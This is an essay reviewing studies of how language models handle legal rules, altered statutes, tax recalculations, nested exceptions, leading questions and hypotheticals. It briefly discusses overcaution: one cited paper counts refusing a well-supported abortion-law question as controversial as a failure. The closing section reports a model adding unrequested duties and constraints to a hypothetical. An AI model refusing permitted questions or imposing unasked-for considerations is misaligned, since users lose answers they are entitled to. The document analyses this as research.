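Atomic chess, a real but much rarer variant of chess, is a closer parallel to a minority rule. The board and notation are the same, but a capture also removes the pieces around it. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a blunder under atomic rules. The models' moves from these positions reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning reduced the gap. The comparison is harsh because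 Co and Konuganti picked positions where ordinary habits do the most damage, and atomic chess may simply be harder. Minority rules in law are seldom harder than majority ones, so they are a fairer test.

### When models follow misleading text

A model can also give the prompt too much weight. In another task, Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore the passage and answer only from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. So GPT-5.2 did not consistently favor either its memory or the text, and sometimes relied on each when told to use the other.

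Molfetta and colleagues found the second error in law. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its scope. The models answered each question first without the text of the two acts, then with it in the prompt, and then with altered versions. An alteration might change the date an act took effect or reverse which of the two acts prevails. The altered text never stated a wrong answer outright. The prompt also allowed the models to disregard context that seemed misleading.

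The table shows the share of correct answers, along with results from a similar test in medicine. Guessing would earn about 25%.

| Model | EU law, no text | EU law, true text | EU law, altered text | Medicine, no text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 51.5% |
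| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 11.0% |

With altered acts, every model except Llama did worse than guessing, so the changes must have steered them towards particular wrong options. Gemini scored 56.5 points higher with no text than with altered text. This means that on more than half the questions, it answered correctly from memory (or by luck) but incorrectly after reading the altered version. Altering only a fifth of the text lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score to 35.7%, well below its score with no text.

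Some of this deference is reasonable, since a lawyer who received a forged regulation and couldn't look up the real one might well rely on it too. Gemini's deference is harder to justify because it often already had the right answer and was free to reject the text.

Molfetta and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusions that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more easily misled than smaller ones. The two GPT-OSS models resisted false medical text much better than false legal text, but four of the other five models did worse in medicine, and Gemini's performance fell sharply in both. Within model families, the larger Qwen-3 did slightly better on altered law than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models did about equally badly.

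False rules can also carry over into questions about the real world when the prompt shows them at work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested this with FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 items in seven subjects, none of them law. Each item presents a false rule, for example as somebody's personal theory, works through several examples that follow it, and then asks a question that calls for the real answer. The main measure is the Reality Rate:

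Reality Rate = real answers / (real answers + answers that follow the false rule)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer 49.57% of the time and followed the false rule 40.43% of the time, so its Reality Rate is 49.57 / 90.00, or 55.08%. That was the highest rate among the six leading models Li and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest, at 13.56%.

The worked examples lowered the Reality Rate more than the statement of the false rule did. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the prompt for a family of smaller models, the rate rose by about 30 points on average without the examples but by only about 8 without the statement of the rule. This casts some doubt on whether every answer that follows the false rule is a mistake. People often put solved examples in a prompt to get the model to continue a pattern, and the items include no explicit statement that the rule is false. A law professor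 who works through three cases under an invented rule and then sets a fourth would expect students to use the invented rule again.

### Assumed rules and false claims

Whether a model should follow the prompt depends on what the user is doing with the rule. Compare two questions about Dana:

- "Assume that a noncompete clause binds anyone who resigns. Dana resigned. Must she leave her new job?"
- "Dana resigned from a salon in Los Angeles. Since a noncompete clause binds anyone who resigns, must she leave her new job?"

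The first question stipulates a rule, so the answer is yes, and a model that objects that California voids such clauses has misunderstood the question. The second misstates actual law, so the model should correct the claim and tell Dana that she can probably keep her job. Both questions contain the same legal proposition, so the model can tell which answer is right only from the words around it.

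*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses a real example of outdated law. A user asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, a Supreme Court decision on abortion, still controls constitutional challenges in 2026. A good answer explains that the Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs* and that state law may differ. Declining to answer because the topic is controversial also counts as a failure, since a well-supported answer is available.

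A model that always followed the prompt would do well on Doyle and Tucker's questions and badly on Molfetta and colleagues' altered acts. One that always answered from memory would ignore the altered acts, but also the minority and hypothetical rules. A test of whether a model can distinguish the two situations needs matched pairs, like the questions about Dana, and should give credit only when both answers in a pair are right.

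Users often state a legal rule without indicating whether it is real or hypothetical. A user who writes "in my state, a noncompete binds anyone who resigns" may be setting up a hypothetical, repeating what her employer told her, or reporting a new statute that isn't in the model's training data. The safest reply applies the rule as she states it, gives the model's own account of the state's law, and points out the difference.

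### Do models understand what a rule is?

Language models may grasp rules in general even though they make mistakes with rare ones. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) argue in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* that they do, using cases in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to keep unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. A man who brings a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. Readers rate how strongly they agree that each person broke the rule.

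Earlier work showed that models' ratings resemble people's, but the stories used in that work were already online, so the models might have learned the answers. Nunes and colleagues wrote new versions and gave both sets to 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, whose training data ended before the new stories existed. A rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings, on new stories as well as old.

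The researchers had expected the new stories to produce the same ratings as the old ones, but people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the rule's wording in the new stories. Nobody had predicted this shift, so the models could not have learned it from published results. They must have been responding to something in the stories themselves.

Nunes and colleagues also tested whether models were repeating published findings. People who must answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose than people who must wait 15 seconds before answering. A deadline mentioned in a prompt doesn't change how much time a model has, so a model that understands the task should ignore it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it. In a later group of smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which could be a sign of memorization, while GPT-5 mini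 and Qwen 3 changed in ways that people do not. These effects also varied more with the prompt's wording than the effects of the rule's text and purpose did.

The study makes it unlikely that models only repeat ratings they have seen. It is weaker evidence against the broader kind of pattern-matching that Gabay and colleagues describe, because the new stories stay close to the old ones. In one pair, the blind man with a guide dog becomes a disabled man with a service dog. The study also measures how closely the models' ratings match people's, and the guide dog case has no officially correct answer.

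The study doesn't conflict with Doyle and Tucker's results either. Its four rules ban dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes from a home, and the shooting of wild animals. A reader would expect all of these rules, so no better-known rule competes with them. A model could understand what it means to break a rule and still apply the wrong rule to Dana. A café that admits only customers who bring a dog would be a harder test, because a model would have to conclude that a woman who walks in alone is breaking the rule.

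## Whether right answers survive changes to the facts and figures

Changing the figures in a question can show whether a model works out the answer or recalls it, because a memorized answer for an income of $40,000 will be wrong for an income of $48,000. Tax law suits this test well because even a small change in a salary or a rate alters the correct answer, and a computer program can calculate the new one.

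### The tax questions in SARA

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, built the SARA dataset from nine sections of the US tax code, which they simplified to refer only to one another. They wrote 376 short cases, and a law professor checked them. In 276 cases, the model has to judge whether a statement is true, so guessing would score 50%. In the other 100, it has to work out how much tax somebody owes.

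Language models in 2020 scored about 50% on the statements, and they did no better with the statute than without it. In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that GPT-3 judged 71% of 100 statements correctly when given the relevant section and 38% without it, so the text helped.

### New figures and recomputed answers

Holzenberger and colleagues also wrote the nine sections and all the cases in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. Their program answers every SARA question correctly. Anyone who changes a figure in both the text and the program can therefore run the program to get the new answer, without needing a tax lawyer.

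Kordjamshidi and colleagues used this to create SARA+, an extended dataset. GPT-5.2 changed the figures in the cases by up to 30% and made modest changes to those in the statute. The researchers checked the new rules and some of the new cases by hand.

Under one of SARA's tax brackets, an unmarried person whose taxable income is between $22,100 and $53,500 pays $3,315 plus 28% of everything over $22,100. In a made-up example, Alice is unmarried and has a taxable income of $40,000.

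| Version | Taxable income | Rate above $22,100 | Calculation | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $40,000 | 28% | 3,315 + 0.28 × 17,900 | $8,327 |
| New case | $48,000 | 28% | 3,315 + 0.28 × 25,900 | $10,567 |
| New rule | $40,000 | 30% | 3,315 + 0.30 × 17,900 | $8,685 |
| Both | $48,000 | 30% | 3,315 + 0.30 × 25,900 | $11,085 |

The method stays the same when the facts and figures change, as it does for sums in different number bases, so a model that applies it should be equally accurate. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from twelve models that answered directly. The yes-or-no columns cover only the 100 statements that require working with numbers.

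| Model | Yes or no: original | New cases | New rules | Both | Exact tax: original | New cases | New rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 | 82 | 72 | 77 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 86 | 84 | 71 | 73 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
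| o1 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 72 | 65 | 70 | 62 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 85 | 85 | 79 | 59 | 47 | 65 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 | 70 | 61 | 66 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 51 | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 42 | 38 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 76 | 80 | 81 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

GPT-5 lost 13 points on the yes-or-no questions after either change and 25 after both. On the questions asking for exact amounts, it lost only three to six. Paraphrasing alone had lowered scores only slightly, so the new figures, rather than the rewording itself, caused the drop.

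### Does memory explain the drop?

Kordjamshidi and colleagues read the drop as a sign that memorisation had inflated the original scores. The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o support this reading, because these models recognised the fewest SARA items in the contamination quiz and their scores on the yes-or-no questions did not fall.

Memory explains the other models' results less well. Nine of the twelve started at 95% or higher, and after either single change all nine scored between 83% and 86%. If memory had raised their scores, the models that remembered most should have lost the most points. Gemini 3 Pro identified 92% of the original SARA cases in the quiz and GPT-5.1 only 57%, but their scores fell by 13 and 12 points when the cases changed.

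The new statements may also be harder to judge. For the original dataset, Holzenberger and colleagues wrote two cases by hand for each subsection, one where it applies and one where it doesn't, without trying to make the false statements nearly true. In one item, Alice has a single exemption of $2,000 and the false statement puts her total at $6,000, which a model can reject without careful arithmetic.

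For the changed cases, Kordjamshidi and colleagues instead created false statements by raising or lowering the correct tax by about 1% to 5%. In the example, "Alice owes $10,884" would be false because she owes $10,567. A model has to calculate the tax almost exactly to reject that statement, so accuracy could fall on the changed cases even if the model had never seen SARA.

The version with new rules kept the old statements but recomputed whether each was true. Here too, a modest change to a rule can make a true statement only slightly wrong. For example, "Alice owes $8,327" was true under the old rate but is about 4% too low under the new one. A model that still accepts it may remember that the statement was true, or it may have made a small mistake.

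GPT-5 fell further, from 85% with new cases to 73% when the rules changed as well. Near misses can't explain this drop, because both versions contain the same kind of false statement. Memory doesn't easily explain it either. A model that loses the help of its memory should fall to the level of its real ability, and GPT-5's should be higher than that of Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4o, which are both much worse at computing tax. Yet with both changes, Claude Opus 4 scored 85% and GPT-4o 80%.

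Some of the new items may be faulty. If the wording of a case and its Prolog version disagree slightly, a model that calculates precisely from the text will reject a statement that the program counts as true, while a model that only estimates may accept it and be marked correct. This would explain why models that are strong at calculation did worse than weak ones, but it is only a guess. Testing it would require checking whether the strong models all miss the same items.

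Researchers could test the effect of near misses more simply by keeping SARA's cases and rules and replacing only the false statements with ones whose amounts are 1% to 5% off. If GPT-5 then scored about 85%, its lower score on new cases would not show whether it had relied on memory.

The exact-amount questions avoid this problem because they contain no statement to accept or reject. They also provide much clearer evidence of whether the model relied on memory. A remembered total is wrong once the figures behind it have changed, so GPT-5 must have calculated nearly all of the 74% it got right after both changes. Its original score was 80%, so it needed memory for at most about six percentage points of that score.

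*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) counts 96 exact-amount cases in the version of SARA that LegalBench uses, and the percentages in SARA+ are consistent with that number. A difference of six points is therefore about six cases, which could be chance for a single model. But ten of the twelve models did worse after both changes, by 2 to 16 points, so the loss is probably real.

Accuracy on exact amounts fell by an average of about two percentage points with new rules and five with new cases. Claude Opus 4 is the main exception, falling from 49% to 30% under new rules. Models that recalled the old answers would show a large loss whenever the correct answer changed, whichever figures changed it. The small losses for most of the other models suggest that they read the rates in the prompt rather than relying on rates they had learned.

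### Letting a program compute the answer

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the same models translate each case into Prolog and left the rest to the program. "Alice earned $50,000 in 2017" becomes four facts:

```
income_(job).
agent_(job, alice).
amount_(job, 50000).
start_(job, "2017-12-31").
```

The program combines these facts with the statute and works out the tax. GPT-5 scored 95% this way on all four versions of the yes-or-no questions. On questions asking for exact amounts, it scored 83% on the original version and 89% on each changed version. GPT-4o gained the most, from 10% to 82% on the original exact-amount questions.

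Much of this steadiness comes from dividing the work between the model and a Prolog program. If Alice's income rises to $60,000, the model has to copy a different number into one line. If the tax rate changes, the model's task hardly changes, because people wrote the Prolog version of the statute and the researchers supplied the new figures. The program also does all the arithmetic. GPT-4o's improvement therefore shows that it could usually extract the facts of a case, and that its mistakes when answering directly came at a later step, such as choosing the right provisions or calculating the tax.

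The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o could apply a changed statute, because the model was never given one. It also favours the program, which produced the answer key for the changed questions, so the program's answer counts as correct even if it conflicts with the written statute.

Unlike the steadier models, o4-mini saw its score on exact amounts fall from 85% to 69% when only the rules changed, although it was translating the same cases. Something other than the rule change must have affected the result, perhaps ordinary variation between runs. This is another reason not to read much into differences of a few points elsewhere.

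Translation also lowered accuracy on the 172 cases that need no arithmetic, where GPT-5 scored 81% with the program and 90% on its own. The translator has to put every fact in the right position. To record a son, for example, it has to name the child first and the parent second, but to record a father it has to name the parent first. A person would still understand a sentence with the names in the wrong order, but the program derives a wrong answer from it.

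When a model writes a program to work out an answer, a check on the code can catch some of its failures. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, GPT-5 got 76% of the exact amounts right and 24% wrong when it answered directly. When it translated both the statute and the case into Prolog, it got 53% right and 13% wrong, and the system withheld the rest because the code failed a check. When the statute had already been translated by hand, 50% were right and 2% wrong. Someone filing a tax return might well prefer a missing answer to a wrong one, since they can take the question to an accountant.

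### Exceptions to exceptions

Legal rules often have exceptions that have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether models can follow these chains of exceptions. They work with Aethis, a company that sells a rule-checking program as an alternative to asking a language model directly, and their paper compares the two.

Of their 225 scenarios, 99 concern two requirements for becoming a British citizen, 58 an insurance policy for building projects, and 68 an invented law on who may crew a spacecraft. Each prompt contained the rules and a list of facts about the applicant or the claim. Each model answered each prompt three times, and the majority answer counted.

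Under the spacecraft law, an applicant must be ready to fly, which normally means 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. An applicant therefore passes this part of the test if

(500 hours and a licence) or (60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

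A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies by the last route. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant on all three runs, while GPT-5.4 accepted the applicant each time. Opus also rejected a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence who had applied for an orbital mission, although that applicant meets the normal requirement and needs no exemption. Opus may have noticed that the age exemption didn't apply and not checked the normal requirement.

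The table shows how many scenarios each model got wrong. In April 2026 Simpson and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the same prompt and added 16 insurance scenarios.

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | not repeated | 2 of 58 (3.4%) | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 0 of 68 | not tested | 0 of 74 |
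| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 (10.3%) | 1 of 68 (1.5%) | not tested | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 (8.8%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | not tested | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 17 of 68 (25.0%) | not repeated | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 mini | not tested | not tested | 12 of 58 (20.7%) | 9 of 74 (12.2%) |

The leading models made no mistakes on the 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, which can be met by several routes but have no exceptions to exceptions. So the nested exceptions seem to have caused the difficulty, not the number of routes.

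Memory of a real statute is an unlikely cause of the errors, because the spacecraft law is invented and its full text was in the prompt. Arithmetic is also an unlikely cause, because the calculations are trivial. In March, Simpson and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed. It got all 70 answers wrong, misreading the structure of the rule in the same way every time.

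A more explicit prompt, which told Opus to consider each exemption separately, made its answers worse. Opus wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it also wrongly accepted 20, some of whom had 499 flight hours, one short of the minimum. The change made Opus more likely to find an exemption but no better at identifying who qualified for one.

These error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of legal work. The researchers wrote 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing which ones models failed, and a non-lawyer wrote the insurance scenarios. Aethis's own program scored 100%, but an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the rules written for that program. Simpson and colleagues disclose most of this. They also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 did worse with little reasoning, because they couldn't reproduce it.

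By April, Opus 4.6 no longer made most of these errors, although the model name and the prompt were the same. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all of them right on its low reasoning setting and missed one on the default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 also missed one, and Opus 4.7 missed two. Strong models can evidently follow most of these chains, but a user can't assume that an earlier result still holds.

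### Answers that change when the model gets help

In the tests above, a change to the question usually changes the correct answer. In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues instead kept the correct answer the same and gave the model more and more help. A model that has understood a question should not switch from a right answer to a wrong one when it receives a correct hint.

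The researchers used 3,123 four-option questions from the Brazilian bar exam, along with explanations that law professors had written for a website that prepares candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each explanation into parts. A model first answered each question without any of the explanation. It then answered again as the researchers added, one at a time, the relevant facts, the legal issue, the name of the law, the text of the rule, its application to the facts and the conclusion. None of these parts gave the letter of the correct option.

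The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 17 models and settings they tested.

| Model | Question alone | + facts and issue | + name of the law | + text of the rule | + application | + conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 95 | 94 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 mini (low reasoning) | 78 | 74 | 74 | 95 | 96 | 100 |
| Jurema-7B | 67 | 63 | 59 | 70 | 87 | 84 |
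| Gemma 3 27B | 61 | 66 | 67 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46 | 50 | 48 | 69 | 77 | 85 |

These averages don't show which questions a model gets right at first and then wrong. Stable Accuracy excludes these questions from its score, which is the share that a model answers correctly both without help and at every later stage. Random guessing would score almost zero.

Calais and colleagues report that Stable Accuracy was up to 30 points below ordinary accuracy for mid-sized models, but only slightly below it for GPT-5.2. Lucky guesses can explain only part of the larger gap. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, an ordinary accuracy of 61% means that it knows 48% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly. Losing all of those lucky guesses would put its Stable Accuracy only 13 points below its ordinary accuracy. A 30-point gap at that accuracy would mean that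 the model also lost many answers it had not simply guessed.

Some of the loss may be unrelated to the hints, because a model that answers the same question several times will sometimes change its answer. Calais and colleagues partly checked for this by taking a majority vote over three runs with the options in a different order, and most of the instability remained. A stricter control would repeat the question the same number of times without hints.

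Stable Accuracy doesn't distinguish reasoning from recall, either. The questions date from 2010 to 2025 and are public, so a model could have memorised the correct options. It would then choose them at every stage and get an excellent score. GPT-5.2's stability therefore shows that its answers are firm, but they could come from either reasoning or recall.

Giving the weaker models the name of the law helped very little, but giving them the text of the rule raised accuracy by 21 points for both GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 27B. These models probably didn't know the law itself, but they could use it once they had it. The supplied text may also have made the questions easier, since an expert had already picked out the one rule that mattered.

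More legal knowledge doesn't always make a model's answers more stable. Jurema-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on Brazilian law, answered 67% of the questions correctly without help, compared with 52% for the original model, but it was more likely to abandon a correct answer later. The researchers examined questions on which only Jurema had done this and found that it usually misstated a legal rule. In one case it treated a daily penalty in a contract as if a court had imposed it, and concluded that a judge could not reduce it.

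### What the wrong answers can reveal

As in Dana's noncompete case, the wrong answers can help identify the cause. Suppose a model is given the version of Alice's tax question with both the new income and the new rate, where the correct answer is $11,085.

| Model's answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| $8,327 | It recalled the original answer, or missed both changes |
| $10,567 | It used the new income but the old, familiar rate |
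| $8,685 | It used the new rate but the old income |
| $11,805 | It applied the rule correctly but swapped two digits |
| A different amount on each run | Its reasoning is unstable |

Only the first two answers point towards memory. The second is the error a model might make by applying a familiar majority rule when the prompt states a rarer one. Analysing the exact-amount questions in SARA+ this way could show how much of the remaining loss comes from memory. The yes-or-no questions could not, because a model's answer of "true" to a false statement doesn't show what amount it reached or how.

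On the evidence so far, recall is at most a minor cause of GPT-5's errors on the changed tax questions. GPT-4o's failures on exact amounts seem to come from misapplying the rules or miscalculating, since it did well once a program handled those steps. Opus 4.6's mistakes with the spacecraft law came from consistently misreading a rule it had been given. The mid-sized models on the Brazilian exam often reached the right answer but then failed to keep it.

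## How models respond to hypothetical cases

Law students learn to assume that the facts of an exam hypothetical are true and complete. A model that does not assume this is treating the hypothetical as a real legal problem. It may question the stated facts, add facts or law from outside the question, ask which state the events happened in, recommend seeing a lawyer, or decline to advise. Most of these responses would lose marks in an exam, but a client may need them. A model can also make the opposite mistake and answer a client as if she had already given all the relevant facts.

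### One dispute in three wordings

Here is a made-up dispute about a deposit, worded as an exam question:

> Assume that a landlord must return a tenant's deposit, or send her an itemised list of deductions, within 30 days after she moves out. A landlord who misses the deadline may keep none of the deposit. Priya moved out on 1 June, leaving a burn on the kitchen counter that cost $400 to repair. On 10 July her landlord sent her a list and returned her $1,500 deposit, less $400. May he keep the $400?

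A lawyer acting for Priya might write:

> My client vacated on 1 June. On 10 July, the landlord sent an itemised statement withholding $400 for a burn on the counter, which my client admits causing. Under the statute, he had 30 days to send it and forfeits the deposit if he is late. Does he have any basis for keeping the $400?

Priya herself might write:

> my landlord kept $400 of my deposit for a tiny burn on the counter that I'm pretty sure was there before?? I moved out at the beginning of June and his letter only just came. I need that money for rent on the new place. he can't do this, right?

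The only correct answer to the exam question is that the landlord may not keep the $400, even though Priya caused the burn, because the list went out 39 days after she left. As in Dana's case, the question gives the rule, so a model can answer without being told where Priya lives.

The lawyer wants the same rule applied but also wants to hear about anything outside it that could help the landlord. In some states, for example, a landlord doesn't have to return the deposit until the tenant gives him a forwarding address in writing.

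Nobody can safely answer Priya's own message with a plain yes or no, because she doesn't name her state or give the date of the letter. She also isn't sure about the burn, which could decide the case in a state without the forfeiture rule. A good reply would explain that many states set a deadline, then ask where she lives and when the landlord sent the letter.

These messages differ in content as well as tone, so if a model did worse on Priya's message, the cause could be her informal style, her leading question or the missing facts. A cleaner test would also include an anxious message that contains every fact and rule in the exam question, and an exam question with the same omissions as Priya's message. Researchers have tested parts of this comparison, but there is little direct evidence on all of it.

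### Taking the exam out of the instructions

Ovcharov tested the simplest change, which is to stop telling the model it is taking an exam. He showed models the full text of 400 of the filtered items from the Ukrainian judges' exam under each of five instructions. The table gives the share of correct answers under four of them.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
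| Original | 95.7% | 73.8% | 57.8% |
| Exam framing removed | 96.2% | 75.5% | 57.3% |
| Minimal, with no framing | 96.3% | 74.0% | 61.0% |
| Model told to act as an expert | 96.0% | 75.7% | 59.8% |

Removing the exam framing changed Sonnet's score by about seven items out of 400 and GPT-5.6's by about two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Ovcharov kept the four lettered options in each item, so the items still looked like exam questions. If models recognise such items as tests, they probably do so from the options. The models also had to answer with a letter, so they couldn't add a disclaimer or ask about a missing fact. The experiment shows that the exam label hardly affects accuracy on these items, but it can't show how a model would respond to the same legal problem in a message from a client.

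### Leading questions

Priya ends her message with "he can't do this, right?", which invites the model to agree. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such questions sway nine open models with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The legal material comes from two LegalBench tasks. In one, the model reads a person's account of a problem and decides whether it concerns consumer law, the courts, employment or torts. In the other, it has to recognise hearsay. The researchers kept each text fixed and varied the question, sometimes naming the right answer ("This is a courts question, right?") and sometimes a wrong one.

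The models answered neutral multiple-choice questions correctly 55% to 62% of the time. Their accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question suggested the right answer and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one. These averages combine 200 legal texts, 200 personal finance texts and 100 medical cases. Within each model family, larger models were better at giving consistently correct answers despite a wrong suggestion.

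On the yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version correctly for any text in any subject, including law. This is a very demanding standard, because each legal text came with about 60 versions. A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would get all 60 right for only about 5% of the texts. The models in this experiment averaged just 52% to 61% on individual yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would earn 50%.

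Some of the labels are also debatable. In one text, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The benchmark labels this text "courts" and marks a model wrong if it agrees that this is a consumer question. But the benchmark's description of consumer issues includes small claims about the quality of a service. A model that answers yes to both labels may tend to accept any label it is given, or it may have correctly identified a problem that belongs to both categories.

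Kim and colleagues limited the models' answers to a few tokens and left step-by-step reasoning and commercial models to later work. Their results are a reason to test stronger models on leading legal questions, but they don't show how well those models would do.

### The same insurance dispute, nine questions

The way a question is asked can also change a model's answer, even if it doesn't suggest an answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not ready for the bench* with 138 hypothetical insurance disputes, many of which depend on the meaning of a vague word. In one, Steve's policy covers his car and its accessories while they are in or on the car. An accident damages his GPS device, and the model has to say whether ordinary English speakers would consider it an accessory that the policy covers.

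The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine wordings. They asked whether the policy covered the loss, whether it did not, and whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that it did or did not. They also offered the two answers as lettered options, in both orders. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a dispute and a model produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

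Much of this inconsistency may come from a tendency to answer "yes" or choose option A regardless of the dispute. In four of the seven yes-or-no wordings, "yes" means that the policy covers the loss, and in the other three it means the opposite. A model that always answered "yes" and always chose option A would therefore seem to find coverage under five wordings and deny it under four. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B split its answers five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, which is consistent with this tendency.

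GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same judgment under at least eight wordings in 68 disputes, and under at least seven wordings in 125 disputes. Some of its inconsistencies may come from questions that people also find confusing, such as whether they disagree that John is not covered.

The disputes have no official answers, so Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with 1,338 people who had judged the same disputes in an earlier study. Most people found coverage in 84 disputes and not in the other 54. The models' judgments correlated weakly to moderately with people's, depending on the model and the wording. All the models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. The study still shows why researchers who compare an exam question with a client's message should first check how much the answers vary between two versions of the exam question.

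### Judges, students and GPT-4o on the same appeal

Experienced lawyers may treat a case differently than students do, even when everybody knows it is invented. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. They took the experiment from an earlier one with 31 US federal judges, which law students had also done.

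GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, and the students' decisions followed the same pattern. The defendant's portrayal influenced the judges, but precedent did not. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they concluded that it is a "formalist judge".

GPT-4o and the students may have treated the appeal as an exam while the judges treated it as a real case, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not include a real appeal for comparison. Exams reward students for finding the relevant precedent and following it, and a judge who has sentenced people may find it harder to ignore who the defendant is. However, the judges knew that their decision would have no real consequences. The human sample is also small, with only about eight judges per version if each judge saw one of the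 four.

The comparison also doesn't show that either approach is better. A client whose case depends on a clear precedent would want an adviser who follows it, but she would also want to know if something else is likely to sway the judge. An adviser who reads every case as GPT-4o read this one might not warn her.

### When a model adds facts and duties of its own

Research outside law has examined more closely how realistic detail changes a model's decisions. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with two equally likely results. Some choices were bare games with tokens, and others were realistic stories about matters such as medicine, farming or a pension fund.

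Most models compared the averages in both settings, but Claude Opus 5 did not. In the token game, with a gamble worth ten tokens on average, it switched to the sure amount at about nine tokens when choosing for itself and at about eight when the prompt said it was choosing for a person. In six of the realistic stories it was strongly risk-averse, meaning it would give up more than 20% of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in a story about investing teachers' pensions.

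Opus 5's explanation of its pension decision illustrates one way to treat a hypothetical as real. In one version, the choice was between a certain return of 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus chose the certain return, although it wrote that the gamble had the higher average. The reasons it gave were that pension promises are largely fixed, that a shortfall could lead to benefit cuts, and that fiduciary duty and the prudent investor standard weighed against the gamble. None of these considerations appeared in the prompt. A pension trustee would expect an adviser to raise them, but they would be irrelevant to an examiner who had asked only which fund has the higher expected return.

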